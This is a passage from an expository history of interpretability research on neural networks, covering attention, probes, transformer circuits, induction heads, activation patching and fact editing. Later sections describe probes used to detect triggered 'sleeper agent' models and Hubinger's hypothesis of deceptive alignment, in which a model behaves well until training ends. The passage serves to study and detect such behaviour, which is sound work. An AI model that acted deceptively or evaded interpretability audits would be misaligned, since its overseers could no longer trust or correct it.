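These patterns were correlational. In the same year, Voita and colleagues provided causal evidence by removing heads from a translation model. They removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, with little loss of quality. Heads with recognizable roles, including grammatical ones, tended to be removed last.

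The dispute that followed was about using attention more ambitiously, to explain individual decisions. Developers often displayed attention weights as a heat map over the words, as if the highlighted words were the reasons for the output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice in "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), with two experiments on LSTMs that had an added attention layer.

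In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, its gradient and the change in output when they removed it. The correlations were usually weak. They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. They could also find very different weights that gave nearly the same output. For example, a negative film review might keep its rating whether the model attended most to "waste" or to "was". There were exceptions, such as a set of hospital records in which a few words strongly indicated diabetes.

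Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in "Attention is not not Explanation" (2019) that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text, which does not produce a model that anyone could have trained. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, but training a complete model left less freedom to vary the weights than changing them one text at a time.

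Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred the attention weights from the original and alternative models to a simple network that processed each word without context. The original weights helped this network more than weights it learned itself, while the alternative weights made it worse. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On some datasets, however, they found that a model with equal weights on every word did almost as well as one with learned attention, so attention could explain little there.

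Jain and Wallace had shown that more than one heat map can fit the same model output. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that a heat map can still be informative, and argued that whether it counts as an explanation depends on whether the user needs a unique one. Neither result settles whether a large weight on a word reflects that word itself. An LSTM's hidden state at "was" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a large weight there may reflect "waste". The experiments also do not refute Clark's findings, which concerned what particular heads in BERT do across many sentences.

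### A neuron that changes its meaning

Other researchers interpreted BERT's neurons by reading the sentences that activated them most, as Olah's team had done with photographs. In "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google described how this method can mislead. A neuron's top sentences often shared an obvious pattern, which suggested that the neuron encoded a simple concept. But when the team repeated the search in another dataset, the neuron's top sentences often shared a different pattern. Directions made from several neurons had the same problem.

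Bolukbasi's team traced the illusion partly to the datasets. Each dataset, such as a collection of questions or of sentences from books, covers a narrow range of English and tends to occupy its own region of BERT's activation space. Within one region, the sentences farthest along a given direction are often close to one another and therefore similar in meaning. A researcher who looks at only one dataset may mistake a property of that region for the meaning of the neuron. The team recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

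### Probes as detectors

Researchers still use control tasks, now on much larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognizing the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, with AUC higher by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

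Probes have also found a use in which the old objection matters less. Someone who wants an alarm for dangerous behavior needs to know that the behavior is occurring, and a probe can help with that even if it reads information the model never uses. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appears, such as a particular year in the prompt. The team averaged the activations for a model's "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

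u = mean(h for "yes") − mean(h for "no")

The alarm score for a new input is h · u. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to find u included neither the trigger nor the bad behavior. MacDiarmid's team thought the task was easy because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated the two groups. A model that developed a harmful goal on its own might not have such a clear difference in its activations.

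Using a linear probe as a detector takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations. Linear probes have therefore become a baseline for newer tools, including sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues recommend them for detection and for generating hypotheses, but not as the basis for judging that a model is safe. If a probe detects no dangerous intent, the model may have none, or it may represent that intent in a way the probe cannot detect.

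## Transformer circuits and induction heads, 2021 to 2023

The circuits researchers left image networks because language models were becoming more capable and more widely used, and nobody could explain how they worked. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could translate or answer questions after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In 2021 Chris Olah and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, a company that builds language models and studies their safety. His team pointed out that developers and users kept discovering new capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model was trained. The team also knew of no project that had tried to reverse-engineer a transformer as they had tried to do with InceptionV1.

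In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started small, studying transformers with at most two layers and no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary neurons that usually follow the attention heads in each layer. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers, each with a set of attention heads and an MLP.

### The residual stream

At each position in the text, the residual stream starts as a vector that represents the token there (a word or piece of a word). Every attention head and MLP reads the vector by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes by adding its own output:

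final vector = token's initial vector + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

At the end, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token that could come next.

Reading and writing are linear, apart from a rescaling step that the team set aside. Researchers can therefore multiply an early layer's write matrix by a later layer's read matrix. The product, which the team called virtual weights, shows how strongly the later layer responds to the earlier one, even if many layers lie between them.

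The residual stream is also hard to interpret directly. Rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything. It is crowded too, because one MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension in it. Some neurons and heads seemed to free up space by writing the negative of what an earlier component had written.

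### Where a head looks and what it copies

Engineers usually describe an attention head with four matrices, named query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues showed that only two products of these matrices matter. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, the head's output at position i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

and its attention weights Aᵢⱼ come from applying a softmax to the scores

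xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

The product W_QᵀW_K, the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The product W_OW_V, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from those positions and how that affects the prediction. Researchers can study the two separately. If they record an attention-only model's attention weights and hold them fixed, the model becomes a linear function of its input tokens.

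### Models with zero, one and two layers

A transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current token alone, so at best it can learn which token usually comes next, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A one-layer model adds what the team called skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C". On reaching B, a head attends back to an earlier A and raises the score of C. For example, "keep … in" makes "mind" more likely, and "keep … at" makes "bay" more likely. The QK circuit relates B to A, and the OV circuit relates A to C, so no part of the head depends on all three tokens. A head that has learned both phrases must therefore also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The team found many such errors by reading the weights.

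With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table for one OV circuit has roughly 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues said they understood the one-layer model as one might understand a giant linear regression. They fully understood the algorithm, but the model contained far too much detail for anyone to keep in mind.

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of first-layer heads. This allows a new algorithm, which the team named the induction head. Their diagram of the connections between heads originally showed all the induction heads relying on a single first-layer head. They later found a bug in their code, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also used another first-layer head.

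### An induction head in one sentence

Suppose a model has to continue the text "Mrs Ortega thanked the nurse, and the nurse thanked Mrs", and each word is one token.

1. At the position of "Ortega", a first-layer head attends to the token just before it and writes into the residual stream that this token was "Mrs". It does the same everywhere, so "thanked" carries the information that "Ortega" came before it.
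2. At the final "Mrs", the QK circuit of a second-layer head searches for an earlier position marked as following "Mrs". It finds "Ortega".
3. The head's OV circuit copies "Ortega", which raises its score as the next token.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because the position of "Ortega" holds no record of the previous token for its heads to read. It might still predict "Ortega" if the name often followed "Mrs" in its training data. An induction head does not need such statistics. When Elhage and colleagues gave their model a random token sequence repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the earlier copy of the token that would come next.

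The example is also relevant to the dispute over attention as explanation. A heat map of the second-layer head would correctly highlight "Ortega", but it would not show that the head depends on another head to find it. Gradient-based attribution could also miss this dependence, because once a head gives nearly all its attention to one position, a small change to the input barely affects that attention. The first "Mrs" may therefore receive a low attribution score.

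### A sudden change during training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much lower the model's average loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The loss is −ln p when the model gives probability p to the correct token.

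The team followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with at least two layers, the difference was below 0.15 until the model had trained on roughly 2.5 billion tokens, and reached about 0.4 by 5 billion. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and never improved much.

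The models' predictions changed as the theory would suggest. The models became better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name recurs, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This evidence was correlational, so the team also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each position's key, the vector that other positions' queries are compared with, could include part of the previous position's key. This allows a single layer to form an induction head. One-layer models with this change went through the sudden improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The team also ablated trained models by removing one head at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

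They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence was weaker for large models because the team had no full set of ablations for them and only about 15 training snapshots of each. Large models may also learn many ways of combining heads at the same time, including induction heads. In that case, induction heads and the improvement would appear together even if other mechanisms caused most of the improvement.

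The team also suggested that an induction head might match similar tokens as well as identical ones, because copying text alone seems too simple to explain what large models do with a prompt. In their largest model, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the right words when translating between English, French and German. Another directed about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the correct category in a made-up labeling task. The team presented these few selected heads only as evidence that the idea was plausible.

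### How much in-context learning do they explain?

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) later confirmed that models abruptly learn to continue repeated sequences, and found that larger models learn this sooner. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), induction heads take longer to emerge when the training texts are longer.

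Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, supplied some of the missing ablations for larger models. They removed a small share of the induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. This reduced performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%, to nearly random. On language tasks, the models did little better with examples in the prompt than without them.

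Other results suggest that other components contribute alongside induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers removed every induction head from three models and tested them on artificial sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but stayed above chance in the one with 3 billion. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the top induction head clearly harmed copying in three small models but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head.

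*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". The two mechanisms are correlated, so an experiment that removes induction heads may also disrupt the function-vector mechanism.

Induction heads therefore contribute to in-context learning in models much larger than toy models, but nobody has shown that they account for most of it in large ones. Crosbie and Shutova tested particular tasks, whereas Olsson and colleagues measured average loss on ordinary text, where plain repetition has a large effect on the result.

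Models seem to form many induction heads because they need some way to copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in component for copying. On one test these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better.

### A network that adds by rotating

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a transformer that included an MLP. Its only task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 20 is 7, because the count returns to 0 after 112.

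The team trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to almost 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalization in 2022 and called it grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it computes the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention heads and MLP then combine them using identities from school trigonometry:

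cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. The wrap from 112 to 0 needs no extra step because angles repeat after a full circle.

A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, but with k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

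The team checked the explanation by editing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output scores made its loss much worse, while keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with the formulas they had derived. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3%. This was a closer match than the handmade curve detectors had achieved, although on a far simpler task.

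Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to study training with two measures. Restricted loss measures how well the network does when only the five frequencies remain in its output, and excluded loss measures how well it does on the training examples when they are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which meant that the network was gradually switching to the trigonometric algorithm, though its accuracy on new pairs remained poor. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorized.

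The sudden improvement thus had a gradual cause that researchers could measure from earlier stages of training. But the measures could not have warned them of the jump, because the team needed the five frequencies to calculate the measures and got those frequencies from the finished network. The team also acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical operations to test whether different networks learn the same circuits. The evidence is mixed even for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different circuit for the same task.

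### The unread MLP layers

These results encouraged researchers who hoped to understand much larger models. The forum post *transformer circuits* called the videos that accompanied the 2021 paper "absolutely fascinating". Neel Nanda, who worked on all three projects, said on the podcast AXRP that his colleagues had first found induction heads in two-layer models and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. That was the main evidence that findings from toy models could apply to large ones. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a more complex circuit of attention heads in GPT-2.

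Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis had taken a great deal of manual work on a small network with one task, and that larger models would require automated methods. MLPs were a more basic obstacle. Elhage and colleagues noted that MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Even the remaining third cannot be fully analyzed without them, because many attention heads interact with MLPs.

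In the modular-addition network, most MLP neurons followed a single frequency, so the team could describe each with a short formula. Elhage and colleagues had little success finding neurons this clear in language models. The main exception was neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. In February 2023 Olah still described the lack of progress on MLPs as the 2021 paper's biggest weakness.

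## Testing explanations by intervention, 2020 to 2024

Nobody could tell from a language model's weights what its MLPs computed, so many researchers changed parts of a working model and measured how its output changed. These experiments also answer the main objection to probing, which is that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. For example, a probe may predict a word's part of speech perfectly from a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, even though that neuron cannot affect the model's output.

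### Removing information

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component to see how the model's output changes. A researcher can set the component's output to zero, but later layers may rely on its usual value, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation instead substitutes the component's average output over many inputs. This keeps whatever the component always contributes and removes only what varies between inputs.

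If many neurons encode a property such as part of speech, ablating one of them reveals little. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed the property from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, then erased the directions the probe had used. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label, then passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

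| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions erased (of 768) | Word accuracy before (%) | After random erasure (%) | After erasing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

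Erasing information about parts of speech harmed BERT's word predictions far more than random erasure, the control. A probe could also detect where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because the procedure erased almost the whole representation space and random erasure was nearly as harmful.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the team hid that word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about parts of speech again made its predictions worse. For example, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Erasing information about where phrases start now lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The procedure also removes only information that a linear probe can extract. When Elazar and colleagues erased a property from an early layer, later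 layers sometimes recovered it.

### Copying activations between runs

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from medical statistics in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its indirect effect through aspirin. Vig's team treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin plays in this example.

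Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned 3.1% probability to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but kept the neuron at its value for "nurse". Unlike a doctor, who can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug, a researcher can run the same sentence through a network with and without an intervention.

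In a related test on pronouns, changing the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144.

Researchers now usually call this kind of experiment activation patching. A typical version has four steps:

1. Run the model on a clean input, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and save its activations. The right continuation is "Mary".
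2. Run it on a corrupted input that changes the answer, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave".
3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Calculate how much of the original score returns.

Suppose the score is the model's output for "Mary" minus its output for "John". If the score is 3 on the clean run, −1 on the corrupted run and 2 after patching one head, then patching that head restores (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 75% of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores.

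This result shows that, for these two sentences, the head's clean activation is enough to restore most of the score. The head may still be unnecessary, because another head might restore just as much. To test whether it is necessary, a researcher copies the corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the score falls. Neither experiment shows what the activation represents or what the head does in other sentences.

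Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested claims about what an activation represents by comparing the network with an explicit algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and stores their sum at location L. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at L with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L holds only the first number, it will be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

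Geiger's team called this swap an interchange intervention. If corresponding swaps have the same effect in the network and the algorithm for all inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Agreement is usually partial, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses accuracy on these swaps to measure how closely the algorithm approximates the network.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, had already found that, on some subsets of their examples, a BERT model followed an algorithm for handling negation. In the 2021 study, BERT scored 88% on a hard test of logical inference and partly matched the algorithm that generated the answers. An LSTM scored 46% and did not match the algorithm even partly.

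A network might store a variable in a direction instead of a set of neurons, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search for such directions. But a more flexible search can also find matches that mean little. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, a complicated enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Researchers therefore have to limit the mapping, as Hewitt and Liang had wanted to limit probes.

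### Locating and editing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They corrupted this prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", then restored one clean activation at a time. They called this procedure causal tracing.

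Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject and that attention later carries them to the end of the sentence.

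They tested this idea by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, the pattern of neuron activations for a subject, into a value v, the information the MLP writes to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the key for "Space Needle" over several short texts to get k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix so that k\* produces v\*:

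Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C describes which keys tend to occur in ordinary text, and Λ is a vector proportional to the difference between v\* and the old value. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, the formula becomes Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ. Any key at right angles to k\* then produces the same value as before, so the edit does not change those memories.

The team used ROME to insert 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The edited model almost always preferred the new answer, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. But ROME's edits worked in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" would not change "The iconic landmark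 in Seattle is the Space Needle".

Averaged over many facts, edits generalized best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had picked out, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) instead compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Tracing placed many facts well outside the layers that researchers usually edited, yet editing layer 6 worked about as well for those facts as for the others. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

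The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. This comparison left little variation for tracing to explain, because ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But the team also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

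Hase and colleagues suggested that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing may still show where a model carries a fact, but a successful edit does not confirm that location.

### A circuit for indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain a whole behavior. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. To identify the indirect object, the model has to find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. Across 100,000 sentences, it gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

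They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination. Their corrupted sentences had three unrelated names. They first found the heads that directly affected the choice of name, then the heads that affected those, and so on. The circuit contained 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
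| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and also signal that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | At the final "to", use these signals to turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
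| Backup name mover heads | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The team discovered the backup heads by accident. To check for heads they had missed, they ablated all three name movers, but the score difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads compensated. Anyone relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. The team suspected dropout was the cause, since this training technique randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

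They then tested the circuit in three ways:

- Faithfulness, in this literature, means that the circuit does the task as well as the whole model. With all other heads mean-ablated, the circuit scored 3.10, or 87% of 3.56.
- Completeness means that the circuit and the whole model still perform alike after a researcher removes the same heads from both. They did when the team removed random sets or whole classes. But a search for the worst set found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original score.
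- Minimality means that every head matters. Each changed the score by at least 1% of the original, provided the team first removed a suitable set of other heads.

A smaller circuit that left out the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's score, closer than the full circuit did, but it failed even the easier completeness tests. A high faithfulness score therefore does not show that researchers have found everything the model uses.

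Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the circuit rules out repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. The team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead of "Mary" caused almost no errors, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause them. The team admitted that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They had also left the MLPs out of their analysis, although the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

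### Checking and finding circuits automatically

In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues, also at Redwood, proposed causal scrubbing, a general test of hypotheses about circuits. Such a hypothesis implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given component. Causal scrubbing replaces the component's activation with one from a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left something out.

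Wang's team had run a similar check on the duplicate token and induction heads, which they thought signaled the position of the first "John", not the name itself. Copying in activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position barely changed the score, but altering the position signal lowered it almost as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Causal scrubbing applies such replacements throughout a circuit at once. A hypothesis can pass this test and still be wrong, because errors in different parts can cancel out.

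Finding the circuit had taken a lot of manual work. Arthur Conmy, a member of Wang's team, automated the search with other researchers in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to another. It works backwards from the output, replacing the activation at each edge with the one from a corrupted run and measuring how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a threshold the researcher sets, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

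On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. It recovered most of the known circuits it was tested on, but those circuits may be incomplete. ACDC can also miss redundant parts. If two heads do the same job, deleting the first changes little, so ACDC may keep only the second.

ACDC needs a separate run for each edge it tests. Even patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at each of 15 token positions takes 2,160 runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, uses gradients to estimate all these effects in two forward passes and one backward pass.

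### How patching can mislead

The result of a patching experiment depends on the corrupted input. If "Mary gave" replaces "John gave", the original and corrupted sentences contain the same two names. A head that only recognizes names may behave the same way in both, so patching it changes nothing and the researcher may conclude that it is irrelevant. Mean ablation raises a similar problem. An average over ordinary examples would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, so Wang's team averaged over sentences with three different names.

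Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation method could greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit therefore partly reflects how Wang's team chose to ablate the other heads.

Patching a direction instead of a whole component can produce a stranger error, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Imagine a layer with two neurons. The first is 1 on the clean input and −1 on the corrupted one, but nothing reads it. The second determines the output, but it is 0 on both inputs. A researcher patches the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two:

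new activation = (−1, 0) + [(2, 0) · v]v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Here (2, 0) is the clean activation minus the corrupted one. The patch changes the output by moving the second neuron from 0 to 1, which activates a pathway that the network did not use for either input. The researcher may wrongly conclude that the network stores the relevant information along v. Patching both neurons completely would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged, so comparing the two results can expose the error.

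Makelov's team found such cases in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They also argued that the illusion could explain why ROME can edit a fact in layers that don't store it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions. The dispute is about how often real networks resemble the two-neuron example, which remains valid.

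The indirect-object task is still a standard test case, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because much is already known about its circuit. That published knowledge makes the task less suitable for testing AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads, cites the "canonical" heads from published work, and wrongly credits that work to Anthropic. The right heads may have been described in an agent's training data, so reporting them is weak evidence that the agent could find a circuit nobody has described.

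## The safety case for interpretability, 2018 to 2023

Many of the people who traced circuits in GPT-2 hoped such methods would eventually show whether a powerful AI system was safe. They worried that a model might behave well in every test for a reason that later stopped applying. The pneumonia models were a mild example of this problem, because their low risk scores for asthmatics depended on the intensive care those patients had received.

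In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a possibility they called deceptive alignment. A future model might have a goal its developers did not intend, and work out that training will change this goal if it misbehaves. It would then have a reason to behave well until training ends. A model with the intended goal would also behave well, so tests of behavior might not distinguish the two. They would differ in the computation behind their behavior. The argument was hypothetical, because nobody had seen a model do this.

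### Olah's four hopes

Hubinger (2019) set out Chris Olah's reasons for doing interpretability in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The two had discussed the post at length, but Hubinger warned that it was his own interpretation. Olah had four hopes, which he ranked by importance.

Chris Olah put auditing first. Developers would examine a trained model before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. His team at OpenAI was practicing with an "auditing game". One researcher altered a network, for example so that it labeled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The aim was to catch faults reliably instead of by luck. Evan Hubinger expected audits to help with ordinary faults, as long as the model was not trying to deceive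 the tools.

Olah also hoped that developers would design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. He compared developers to people who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood, and so don't know what to worry about in a bigger one. Once they have seen an engineer calculate the loads on one bridge, they will notice when nobody has done so for another.

His third hope was that people could give a model feedback on how it reached a decision as well as on the decision itself. Olah and his co-authors had suggested this in their 2018 article on combining feature visualization with attribution, but they warned that a model might learn to look right in the interface while still computing something else.

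The last of the four was "microscope AI", a term coined by Nick Cammarata. Developers would train a model to predict data but never let it act, and people would study its internals to learn what it had discovered about the world. Olah expected AI agents to outcompete such systems, so he put most of his hope in the other three.

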